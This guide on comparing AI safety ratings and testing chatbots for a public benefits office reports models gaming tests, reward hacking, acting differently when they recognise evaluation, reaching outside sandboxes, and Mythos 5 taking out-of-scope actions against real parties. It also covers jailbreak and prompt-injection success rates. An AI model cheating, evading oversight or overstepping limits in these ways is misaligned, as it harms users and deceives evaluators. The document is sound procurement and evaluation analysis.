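Some safety ratings assess how a developer behaves as a company. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, including how companies test for dangerous abilities and how they treat whistleblowers.

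The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall grade. Anthropic got the highest, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

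Every domain counts equally, so a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities affects its overall grade as much as the harms its products cause now. A county would reasonably weigh these differently. In the "current harms" domain, which includes user privacy and responses to serious incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- and Meta got a D-, although Meta scored higher than both overall. The institute publishes the evidence for each indicator, so someone at the benefits office could read only the pages on privacy and incidents.

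The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves, or easily tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* calls the index more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. That seems right, and the index could inform a five-year contract that ties an agency to one developer, because the agency will depend on how that company handles future models.

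Other ratings focus on the people who will use the product. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, assesses the risks AI products pose to children and teenagers. For a youth charity choosing a homework helper, its ratings are a better starting point than cyber tests. They could mislead a benefits office, because a feature that is dangerous for a lonely 13-year-old may be harmless in a tool that explains housing rules to adults.

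Raters can also build a score around a set of values. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* ranks 17 models by how well they respect human rights, support democracy, stay historically accurate and avoid socially harmful actions. The scores, from early 2026, are preliminary. They might interest a museum or a civic education charity if it shares the values behind them.

The table below sets out who is behind the main sources and which purchase each could inform.

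| Source | Who runs it | What it compares | How often it changes | A purchase it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, which pays for the public tests | Named models, often as agents | As developers release models | An agent that acts on residents' cases |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Chat models and finished chat systems | As MLCommons tests systems and revises the benchmark | A public chatbot that might produce abusive or dangerous content |
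| AISI tests | UK government | Selected advanced models, sometimes without safeguards | Report by report | Systems that could give an attacker access to a network |
| AITE | NIST, part of the US government | Models that developers volunteer | Continuously, in four phases | Video analysis, perhaps; more if buyers supply tests |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Nine developers | Twice a year | A long contract with one developer |
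| Common Sense Media ratings | A nonprofit | AI products that young people use | Product by product | A tool for a school or youth charity |

### Why the rankings disagree

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one test of cheating and worse on another. Google ranks third of the three on several lists but near the top on a different hazard.

| Test or rating | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
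| Gray Swan, cheating (lower is better) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| AISI, attempted cheating in cyber tests (lower is better) | 11.4% (GPT-5.5) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) | 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 9.1% (Opus 4.7) | Not tested |
| AI Safety Index, overall | C | C+ | C |
| AI Safety Index, current harms | C | B- | C |
| EuroSafeAI (higher is better) | 76 (GPT-5.5) | 81 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Sixth place (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

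The results of the two cheating tests can both be right. AISI tested older models than Gray Swan and used cybersecurity tasks, while Gray Swan uses more ordinary ones. AISI also counted attempts to cheat, including ones that may not have worked. AISI believes cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, so a company's position can change with its next release. But a buyer can't conclude that OpenAI cut cheating from 14.1% to 0.8%, because nobody has published results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test.

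Google's results differ between tests because the tests measure different hazards. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, but a model that is good at ignoring a stranger's hidden instructions can still take shortcuts of its own. An office whose chatbot reads letters uploaded by residents might reasonably prefer Gemini, while an office that wants an agent to process claims unsupervised might prefer GPT-6.2 Astra.

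*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) finds that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less than others. A buyer who saw only that headline finding would not know that Google's models do well on prompt injection.

A company's grade can also differ from its model's scores. The index's reviewers finished collecting evidence months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and much of what they judged, such as whistleblower policies, doesn't affect how a model answers questions. How well a company is governed therefore doesn't determine whether its model does its job or has an annoying flaw.

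A buyer learns more when a company's rating and a test of its model point the same way. xAI got an F for its conduct as a company, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. A buyer therefore has reason to ask harder questions of a vendor that uses Grok, especially if the product is an agent, though neither result is evidence about how Grok would explain housing benefit.

### Objections to relying on ratings

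Raters may have a commercial reason to score vendors generously. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whose models appear on its tracker, and it is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. But it pays for the public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes its data for anyone to reuse. Its relationship with Nvidia doesn't seem to have led to good marks for Nvidia's models. In Gray Swan's November red-teaming competition, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break. Attacks on it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

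One good example doesn't remove the incentive, and outsiders can't repeat the benchmarks because Gray Swan keeps the test items private. They have to trust that it ran them fairly. Nonprofits have interests too. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A county that doesn't share the institute's view on superintelligence can ignore those indicators, but they still count toward the overall grade.

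The survey covers developers' financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator, and the institute publishes their answers. A buyer who sees "independently tested" in a bid can check whether the developer disclosed a tie that could be a conflict of interest.

Test recognition is harder to deal with. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in ordinary use. Gray Swan, MLCommons and NIST all keep test items private, which stops models from memorising the answers, but a model can still detect that a situation looks artificial.

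A model's ability to recognise tests can change its ranking. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of real jobs. One recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it scores 5%. The other never recognises a test and scores 10%. The first would appear to cheat half as often, even though both behave the same in real work. This is another reason to ignore small gaps between models.

Test recognition is a weaker explanation for very large gaps. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true cheating rate were as high as Grok 4.7's measured rate, Astra would have had to hold back in more than 98% of the runs where it would otherwise have cheated. Anthropic reports a much lower figure for Mythos 5.2, whose suspicions that it was being tested shaped a choice in 43% of test transcripts. That figure comes from a different company's model and uses a different measure, so it isn't conclusive, but it makes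 recognition an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

Whether a model recognizes a test also matters less for some harms than for others. A model can cheat less when it detects a possible test, but detecting one doesn't give it knowledge of a benefit rule that it has never seen. Recognition would therefore distort the results of a shared test of benefits advice less than those of a test of honesty.

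Buyers also can't use unpublished test results. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new US process for advanced AI remained confidential. GSA's tests of the models it offers to agencies are also internal. MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark covers only open-weight models, and its report doesn't name them, so a buyer can't look up a bidder's model.

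Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training their models to answer them. Hiding the models' names during a test can also be useful. In Gray Swan's (2025) competition with AISI, people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models without knowing which was which, so a company's reputation couldn't affect how hard they tried. Neither reason justifies withholding the names after the test. A developer may have better reasons to withhold details of a security weakness, but a vendor can still ask it for a confidential summary.

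The most important objection for the benefits office is that it's buying a model with the vendor's own instructions, filters and benefit rules around it, not a bare model. In the food pantry experiment, a better lookup system reduced errors, and no rating of the model would have shown by how much. Safeguards can similarly change how a model responds to harmful requests, which is why AISI warns that its cyber results don't reflect public deployment.

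Testers can include those additions if they have access to the finished product. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* page notes that AILuminate works on complete systems with filters and guardrails as well as on bare models, and MLCommons has a form for companies that want to test their own. The benefits office could ask each bidder whether it has tested its chatbot this way. A good grade would apply to the chatbot that residents will use, though it wouldn't cover wrong advice about benefits. A small firm may not have the money or time for the test.

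## Putting published safety figures side by side

A buyer who has read the cards, the ratings and some news coverage will have a page of percentages from different tests. For example, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened this one. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8% for cheating. These figures don't show that OpenAI's model is about four times safer, because they come from different tests of different behaviors.

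Comparing Anthropic's figure directly with Gray Swan's would be a mistake. Anthropic counted how often its model took things from outside a faulty enclosure, and Gray Swan counted how often OpenAI's model cut corners on ordinary tasks. A model could often do one without ever doing the other. Anthropic also tested its own model, while Gray Swan is an outside firm that used its own scenarios.

Even "sandbox escape" can mean either reaching outside the sandbox or misbehaving after doing so. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic sandbox-escape test in which recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often. A buyer who sees only a headline such as *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) can't tell which of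 those rates fell.

The 3.1% is meaningful when compared with other results from the same test. Pogorelec gives 39% for the older Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has therefore made this behaviour much rarer since Mythos 5, and its two newer models show it at about the same rate.

The tracker's scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are better for comparing the companies. Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, scored 4.1% on the cheating test, while Astra scored 0.8%.

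### Eight things to check

Before the benefits office puts two figures in the same row of a comparison, it should be able to answer these questions about both:

| Check | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Which model and product did the tester use, and is the vendor offering the same one? |
| Behaviour counted | What did the system have to do for the tester to record a failure? |
| Denominator | Is the percentage a share of attempts, runs, scenarios, answers or people? |
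| Attempts allowed | How many tries did an attacker get? |
| Safeguards | Which filters, instructions and restrictions were on? |
| Grader | Who or what decided that a result was a failure, and did anyone check those decisions? |
| Date | When did the test take place, and what has changed since? |
| Over-refusal | How often did the same system turn away harmless requests? |

Even when the vendor names the version, a different model may answer some of the customer's requests. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A safety figure for Fable therefore doesn't describe every answer its customers receive.

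Testers also disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability" to beat a strong chess program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added that "ability" meant the model's own thinking, the model did not use the engine in any of five runs. Whether the first 20 runs were cheating depends on whether a model's ability includes its use of tools.

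Some published attack success rates have a similar problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the 160 "harmful" requests behind one large jailbreaking study. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous even though it had done little wrong.

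The choice of denominator can change an accurately reported figure tenfold. Gray Swan's page includes results from its public red-teaming competitions, where 2.8% of attempted attacks succeeded (157,308 of 5.7 million). A vendor would naturally quote that figure, while a critic would quote the share of participants who succeeded at least once, which was 26% (1,179 of 4,508).

Standing instructions and restrictions can matter as much as the choice of model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures made Claude models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. In a smaller experiment, the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a task that invited cheating, telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026).

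Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on peralice's wider benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that models that tie on one test will tie on another.

Graders make mistakes too. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both people and AI models can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks that software can detect automatically. A grader's mistakes do most damage to a comparison when they affect one system more than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each of which really fails half the time. The grader is right about 80% of the answers from both. In whole numbers, their example works out like this:

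| In 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 50 |
| Real failures that the grader catches | 38 | 45 |
| Good answers that the grader wrongly marks as failures | 8 | 15 |
| Published failure rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would choose System A because of a difference that exists only in the grading. A vendor needs to report more than its grader's overall accuracy, because the grader here is equally accurate on both systems.

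Over-refusal figures are also incomplete. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. A 55% reduction could be a fall from 20% of requests to 9%, or from 0.2% to 0.09%. Readers also can't tell from this figure how many of the blocked requests were harmless, though Anthropic had acknowledged that Fable 5.1's filters would block some benign uses.

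### From the headline back to the source

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of them. This was one of the most widely reported figures of 2025, appearing under headlines such as *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

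The most common of those issues was sourcing, at 31%, which includes citing a page that doesn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, less than half the headline figure, so most of the issues were not wrong facts. The EBU announced on its website that AI "routinely misrepresents news content".

The headline also left out that the questions were about news. Leaving sourcing aside, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. An average over 30 such questions depends heavily on which ones the broadcasters picked. The journalists knew the stories well, but they work for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content.

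Gemini had significant issues in 76% of answers and Perplexity in 30%, which a buyer might also read as a ranking. Gemini's total came mainly from significant sourcing issues, which affected 72% of its answers. Its result is for a free product from mid-2025, more than a year ago, so it is weak evidence about a paid service built on Gemini 4.

More careful coverage can still obscure what a figure measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% "for the EBU study". The 37% covers only the BBC's part of the new study, so the BBC can compare it with its own earlier result. The overall figure was 45%, which the BBC and the EBU warn against comparing with the first round.

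In another case, a headline replaced a count with one alarming word. In August 2026, Scientific American published Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* under the headline "AI agents went 'rogue' again". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count behind the Anthropic part of the story. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

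The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Neither the word "rogue" nor the 21% figure therefore shows how a benefits chatbot with safeguards would behave. But the test affected real people, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result as only a test.

Press reports also changed the description of the tracker's cheating score. Gray Swan describes the tasks as "ordinary", while Cawley's headline describes them as "complex". Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but the score is a share of runs. A buyer could catch this mistake without knowing anything about AI, because the test has only 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of a scenario.

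### Converting between numbers of attempts

Suppose that one vendor reports that 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed, and its rival reports that attackers succeed 15% of the time within ten attempts. The first product looks much safer. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and doesn't depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The first vendor's 2% per attempt comes to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, within ten attempts, which is worse than the rival's 15%. Converted the other way, the rival's 15% within ten attempts is about 1.6% per attempt.

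The formula is useful for showing that 2% and 15% may be close, but less useful for working out which is lower, because some harmful requests succeed much more easily than others, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain. The first vendor's 2% might mean that one request in 50 always works and the other 49 never do. Ten tries at each request would then still succeed for only 2% of them. The first vendor's rate over ten simple repeats could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 18%, a range that includes the rival's 15%. An attacker who learns from each refusal might do better than 18%.

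Anthropic's prompt-injection results from February 2026 show how far off the formula can be. It predicts that a 17.8% success rate for single attempts will rise to 86% within ten attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200.

Researchers make the same mistake as buyers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that credited one jailbreaking method with an 89% success rate and another with 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each request and could count the best, while the second got one. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The researchers also sent unaltered harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly variable, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Much of a jailbreaking method's apparent success may therefore come from repeated tries rather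 than the method itself.

Press reports sometimes misstate the number of attempts. Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which isn't a whole number of attempts and probably means that 94.3% succeeded within 15 attempts. In Gray Swan's November competition, 11.4% of attempts on the same model succeeded. By the formula, that rate is equivalent to about 84% within 15 attempts, so the two figures may be roughly consistent, although the attacks were different.

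A vendor that has the results of every attempt can calculate both rates directly. Asking for the missing one is better than converting.

### How much a small test can show

If a vendor tested its chatbot 25 times and found one failure, the measured rate is 4%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from 0.1% to 20%. Larger tests narrow it:

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
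|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 25 | 4% | 0.1% to 20% |
| 3 failures in 25 | 12% | 2.5% to 31% |
| 10 failures in 250 | 4% | 1.9% to 7.2% |
| 100 failures in 2,500 | 4% | 3.3% to 4.8% |

The first two rows could represent rival products. One failed three times as often as the other, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be luck. If a vendor reports no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the true failure rate. A product with no failures in 25 trials could still fail about 12% of the time.

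The office should use an online calculator for "exact" binomial intervals. The textbook shortcut gives a range of about −4% to 12% for one failure in 25, and a failure rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this and other methods based on the central limit theorem when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

A small test can still be enough to show that a large difference is real. Hoang had only five runs with the definition, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is very unlikely to be chance.

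All these intervals are valid only if the trials are independent. Repeated runs of one scenario aren't, because they share whatever makes that scenario easy, confusing or tempting. The nine failures in 43 runs at the AI Security Institute give an interval of about 10% to 36%, but only for that one hacking challenge. Another 4,000 runs would make the failure rate for that challenge very precise but add almost no information about failure rates on other challenges.

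In an extreme case, a tester runs five scenarios 20 times each, and the model cheats every time in one and never in the other four. Counting each run separately gives 20 failures in 100, with an interval of 13% to 29%. But the model cheated in only one of five scenarios, and the interval for one in five is 0.5% to 72%.

Most cases fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends "clustered" standard errors when questions come in related groups. These widen the margin of error to account for similarities within each group. A standard approximation of the equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). With 100 runs in groups of 20 and *r* at 0.5,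 the test provides only about as much information as ten independent runs.

Averages over scenarios can also hide where the failures are. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8% on Gray Swan's test. An office whose work resembled that scenario should expect a rate nearer 20%. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer considering an agent can check the results for those most like its own work.

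### Turning a rate into incidents

Percentages below 5% all sound small, so it helps to multiply them by the workload. If a county's agent handled 10,000 tasks a month, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean 80 incidents and 4.1% would mean 410. The second number is quite uncertain, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 120 to 780 incidents.

These counts can serve as forecasts only if the test resembled the real work. A test of cheating has to give the model chances to cheat, and many real tasks may offer none. If only one real task in 20 offered a chance, the same rates would produce about four incidents a month with the first model and 20 with the second. The second model would still cheat five times as often, but the difference might no longer justify paying much more for the first.

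Rates in real use can also be higher than rates in testing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six advanced models in experiments where AI agents could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A county that plans to run many agents on a shared record of cases shouldn't rely on a rate from agents that worked alone.

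A food bank with 200 tasks a month would expect about two incidents at the lower rate and eight at the higher one. Its staff could check every task by hand, so the choice of model might matter less to it than to the county. The severity of the incidents also matters, because 80 missing log entries are a nuisance but 80 wrongly closed applications could leave 80 households without money.

### A ranking, a warning or nothing

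An office can rank vendors only if their results come from the same test, cover the versions on sale, involve comparable safeguards, and differ by more than the uncertainty. The ranking then applies only to the behaviour the tester counted. Gray Swan's results meet this standard for comparing an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) with one built on Grok 4.7 (50.9%). They favour GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2 much less decisively, and an office could reasonably choose between those two based on price or its own trial.

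Many pairs of figures from news reports and vendor pages don't show which product is safer. Examples are the 3.1% and the 0.8%, and also the 2% per attempt and the 15% within ten attempts if neither vendor will supply the missing rate. In such cases, the office should enter "not comparable" and give neither bidder points for its figure. Averaging the numbers or converting them to a common score would only make the comparison look more precise than it is.

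A single figure can still be a warning, even without a rival's figure to compare it with. The nine runs in 43 are a good reason to restrict any agent's internet access, whoever makes it, and the broadcasters' results are a good reason to check that the pages a chatbot cites support its answers. Other companies' products may have the same faults, and nobody has published the results, so the office should ask every bidder about both problems, including bidders whose developers have reported no failures.

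## Testing the candidates before buying

When published figures don't show a clear difference between two chatbots, the benefits office can put the same questions to both and count the mistakes. The best-documented example of a public buyer doing this is GSA, the federal purchasing agency, which tested Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, along with its rivals. GSA's method was sensible, but its later warnings about Grok seem to have had little effect on whether agencies could buy it.

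### How GSA tested Grok

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages. Someone had apparently added a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it sees a user's message, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. A few weeks later GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the agency's testing in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA wanted to test Grok in three set-ups, which a county could partly copy:

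| Set-up | What the tester learns | A version for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | How the model behaves when only its training restrains it | Ask the vendor to run it, since the office can't remove the vendor's instructions |
| A normal system prompt | How it behaves when a customer sets it up properly | Test the finished chatbot |
| A negative system prompt | Whether it holds back when its instructions push it towards harm | Type messages that push it to break its rules, such as a claim to be its supervisor |

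The negative prompt may sound artificial, but one changed instruction had apparently caused the July incident.

GSA approved models by family. Whitman said once the testers had evaluated Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, they would take the results to a safety board, which would decide whether the family met its standards. Approving models by family saves work, but models from one company can differ as much as Google's did in Gray Swan's cheating test, so a county should test the exact model it is buying.

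In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a site where federal staff can try models from several companies. According to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, each model was first evaluated for safety problems such as hate speech, tested on how well it answers questions, and red-teamed. Staff could then compare models and see which had the highest and lowest bias scores. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said agencies were still obliged to do their own vetting of the models.

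Grok wasn't on USAi, GSA's own test site, at launch. GSA said a model's absence wasn't a final decision, and its safety team kept testing Grok. The team tried to reproduce the antisemitic answers, looked for their cause and checked Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias. GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. On 25 September GSA announced that any federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents, but agencies still couldn't try it on USAi.

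### The warnings and what followed

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on 27 February that a GSA team had sent top officials a much less favourable report. According to that report, Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that it too readily complied with harmful requests when it ran without external safeguards. People familiar with the matter said safety concerns were the main reason Grok was missing from USAi. Officials had recently received orders to add xAI's logo to the site, which still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

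GSA's two conclusions about Grok could both be right. Whitman's method could easily produce a good result with normal instructions and a bad one with none. The later report may also have covered different versions or harder requests. Outsiders can't tell what explains the difference because GSA hasn't released the questions, scores or pass mark. Testing with and without instructions matters to buyers because an agency that uses a finished product gets the vendor's safeguards, while one that builds its own chatbot on the bare model has to supply its own.

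The Wall Street Journal's sources also said that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security problems in Grok that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, didn't have. The Pentagon's responsible AI team had circulated memos about Grok's safety. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February 2026, and sources told the newspaper he left partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. When the newspaper asked Johnson for comment, he pointed to a post praising his team.

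The Pentagon still agreed that month to let Grok into classified systems. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA had "followed established procedures" in its review and would keep Grok on schedule. Neither official disputed the GSA team's findings in his statement, and xAI didn't respond to the newspaper.

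The Pentagon may have had reasons that a safety test doesn't measure. xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused that term for Claude. Officials also found Grok good at playing an adversary in war games, where a model that readily does what it's told may be an advantage. That would be a reason to use Grok for war games, but the Pentagon should still consider the warnings for other uses.

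Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defense secretary on 15 March to ask whether the department had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process.

On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Both are cleared for sensitive unclassified data, but that clearance concerns the security of the hosting environment and doesn't show that anyone has fixed the problem in GSA's report. The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, but after the dispute over terms it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August that the label was illegal.

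USAi's *API Documentation* now also lists Grok 4, 4.3 and 4.6 among its 27 models, and GSA still sells Grok for 42 cents. Most of the listed versions are newer than those GSA first tested, so the 2025 and early 2026 findings are weak evidence of how Grok behaves today. But the case shows why a buyer should decide before testing which results would stop a purchase and who has the authority to stop it.

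### A test that a small office can run

The benefits office has already set its limits, such as no more than three wrong refusals of eligibility in 300 questions. It now needs to test every bidder the same way.

The test questions should come from real work. Caseworkers can take them from recent calls and emails, removing names but keeping the spelling mistakes. If a third of callers ask about housing, about a third of the questions should be about housing, because otherwise the overall error rate won't resemble what residents experience. Rare but dangerous cases, such as someone fleeing violence at home, should go in a separate set with its own error count.

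People who speak the local languages should test the chatbot, as CDAC Network recommends in its SAFE AI tools for aid organisations. They catch problems that staff miss, such as an assumption that everyone has identity documents. A chatbot that tells a family in a shelter to upload a utility bill may quote the rule correctly but still be useless to them. CDAC Network also says organisations should pay community members who help design a system, and should treat their test findings as evidence for the launch decision rather than as usability feedback. If Somali speakers find that the chatbot misstates the rules and the vendor can't fix it, the office shouldn't launch it in Somali.

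Before anyone sees an answer, the office should write down what counts as a failure, how many failures it will accept, how it will treat refusals and who settles borderline cases. Otherwise staff will be tempted to excuse mistakes by a vendor whose demonstration they liked. A written rule would also have helped explain why outside experts judged Copilot's answers so poorly after Ireland's Department of Justice tested it.

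The office then asks each vendor's product the same questions in the same week, starting a new conversation for each question. It should test the product it would receive and write down the version and settings, since differences in settings are easy to miss. USAi puts a filter for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence on OpenAI's and xAI's models when agencies connect their own software to them, but not on models from Google, Anthropic or Meta. An agency that sent identical requests to Grok and Claude this way would be comparing Grok plus a filter with Claude alone. That comparison is fine if the agency plans to use the models with those settings, but otherwise it should put the same filter on both.

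When that filter blocks a request, it returns an error message. The tester should record this separately from a refusal by the model, because the two have different remedies. If a filter blocks a resident's question about domestic violence, the vendor may only need to adjust the filter, but if the model refuses to answer, the vendor may have to rewrite the model's instructions or change models.

Markers shouldn't know which vendor's product wrote an answer. A colleague who isn't marking can paste the answers into a spreadsheet, take out product names and shuffle the rows. Two caseworkers should mark the same 50 answers separately before dividing up the rest. If they disagree often, the marking rule is too vague, and they should rewrite it and start again before anyone reveals the names.

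The office will need to repeat the test. USAi advises its users to rerun their tests whenever they change the instructions, switch models or add source documents. The SAFE AI tools divide technical assurance into a stage before launch and an ongoing stage that includes regular stress tests and checks for worsening bias or performance. Some questions should be new each time, because the vendor's system may have recorded the old ones and the vendor could fix only those answers. The contract has to give the office the right to keep testing after the award.

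### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on whether the office wants to check that a chatbot is good enough or find out which of two is better. Checking against a limit takes fewer. Even so, a clean run of 300 questions still allows a true failure rate of nearly 1%, because a chatbot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of one:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Ranking two chatbots usually takes more questions than people expect. Suppose that one really fails on 4% of questions and the other on 8%. The office wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one when the two are equally good. If each chatbot answers its own separate set of questions, the usual formula gives about 550 per vendor:

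| True failure rates | Questions per vendor |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | About 75 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 4% and 8% | About 550 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

With 300 questions per vendor, the office would detect the difference between 4% and 8% only a little more than half the time. Finding no clear difference would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbots are equally safe. The office could still reasonably treat them as tied and choose on price, provided both met the limit.

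A single trial isn't enough to rank vendors. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes a covert test that GAO ran in spring 2026. GAO put each of four chatbots through one attack scenario and did not disclose which was which.

Asking both chatbots the same questions can reduce the number needed, because questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. The office looks only at the questions where one succeeded and the other failed. How much it saves depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

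| Overlap, with true rates of 4% and 8% | Questions needed, asked of both |
|---|---|
| Their mistakes are unrelated | About 550 |
| Both fail on the same 3% of questions | About 290 |
| The worse chatbot fails wherever the better one does | About 195 |

Overlap is likely when the same things cause errors in both products, such as a badly written benefit rule or a question with a missing detail. Two chatbots built on the same model may share many errors. A trial run of 50 or 100 questions would give the office a rough idea of the overlap. Even when pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, caseworkers write one set of 550 instead of two.

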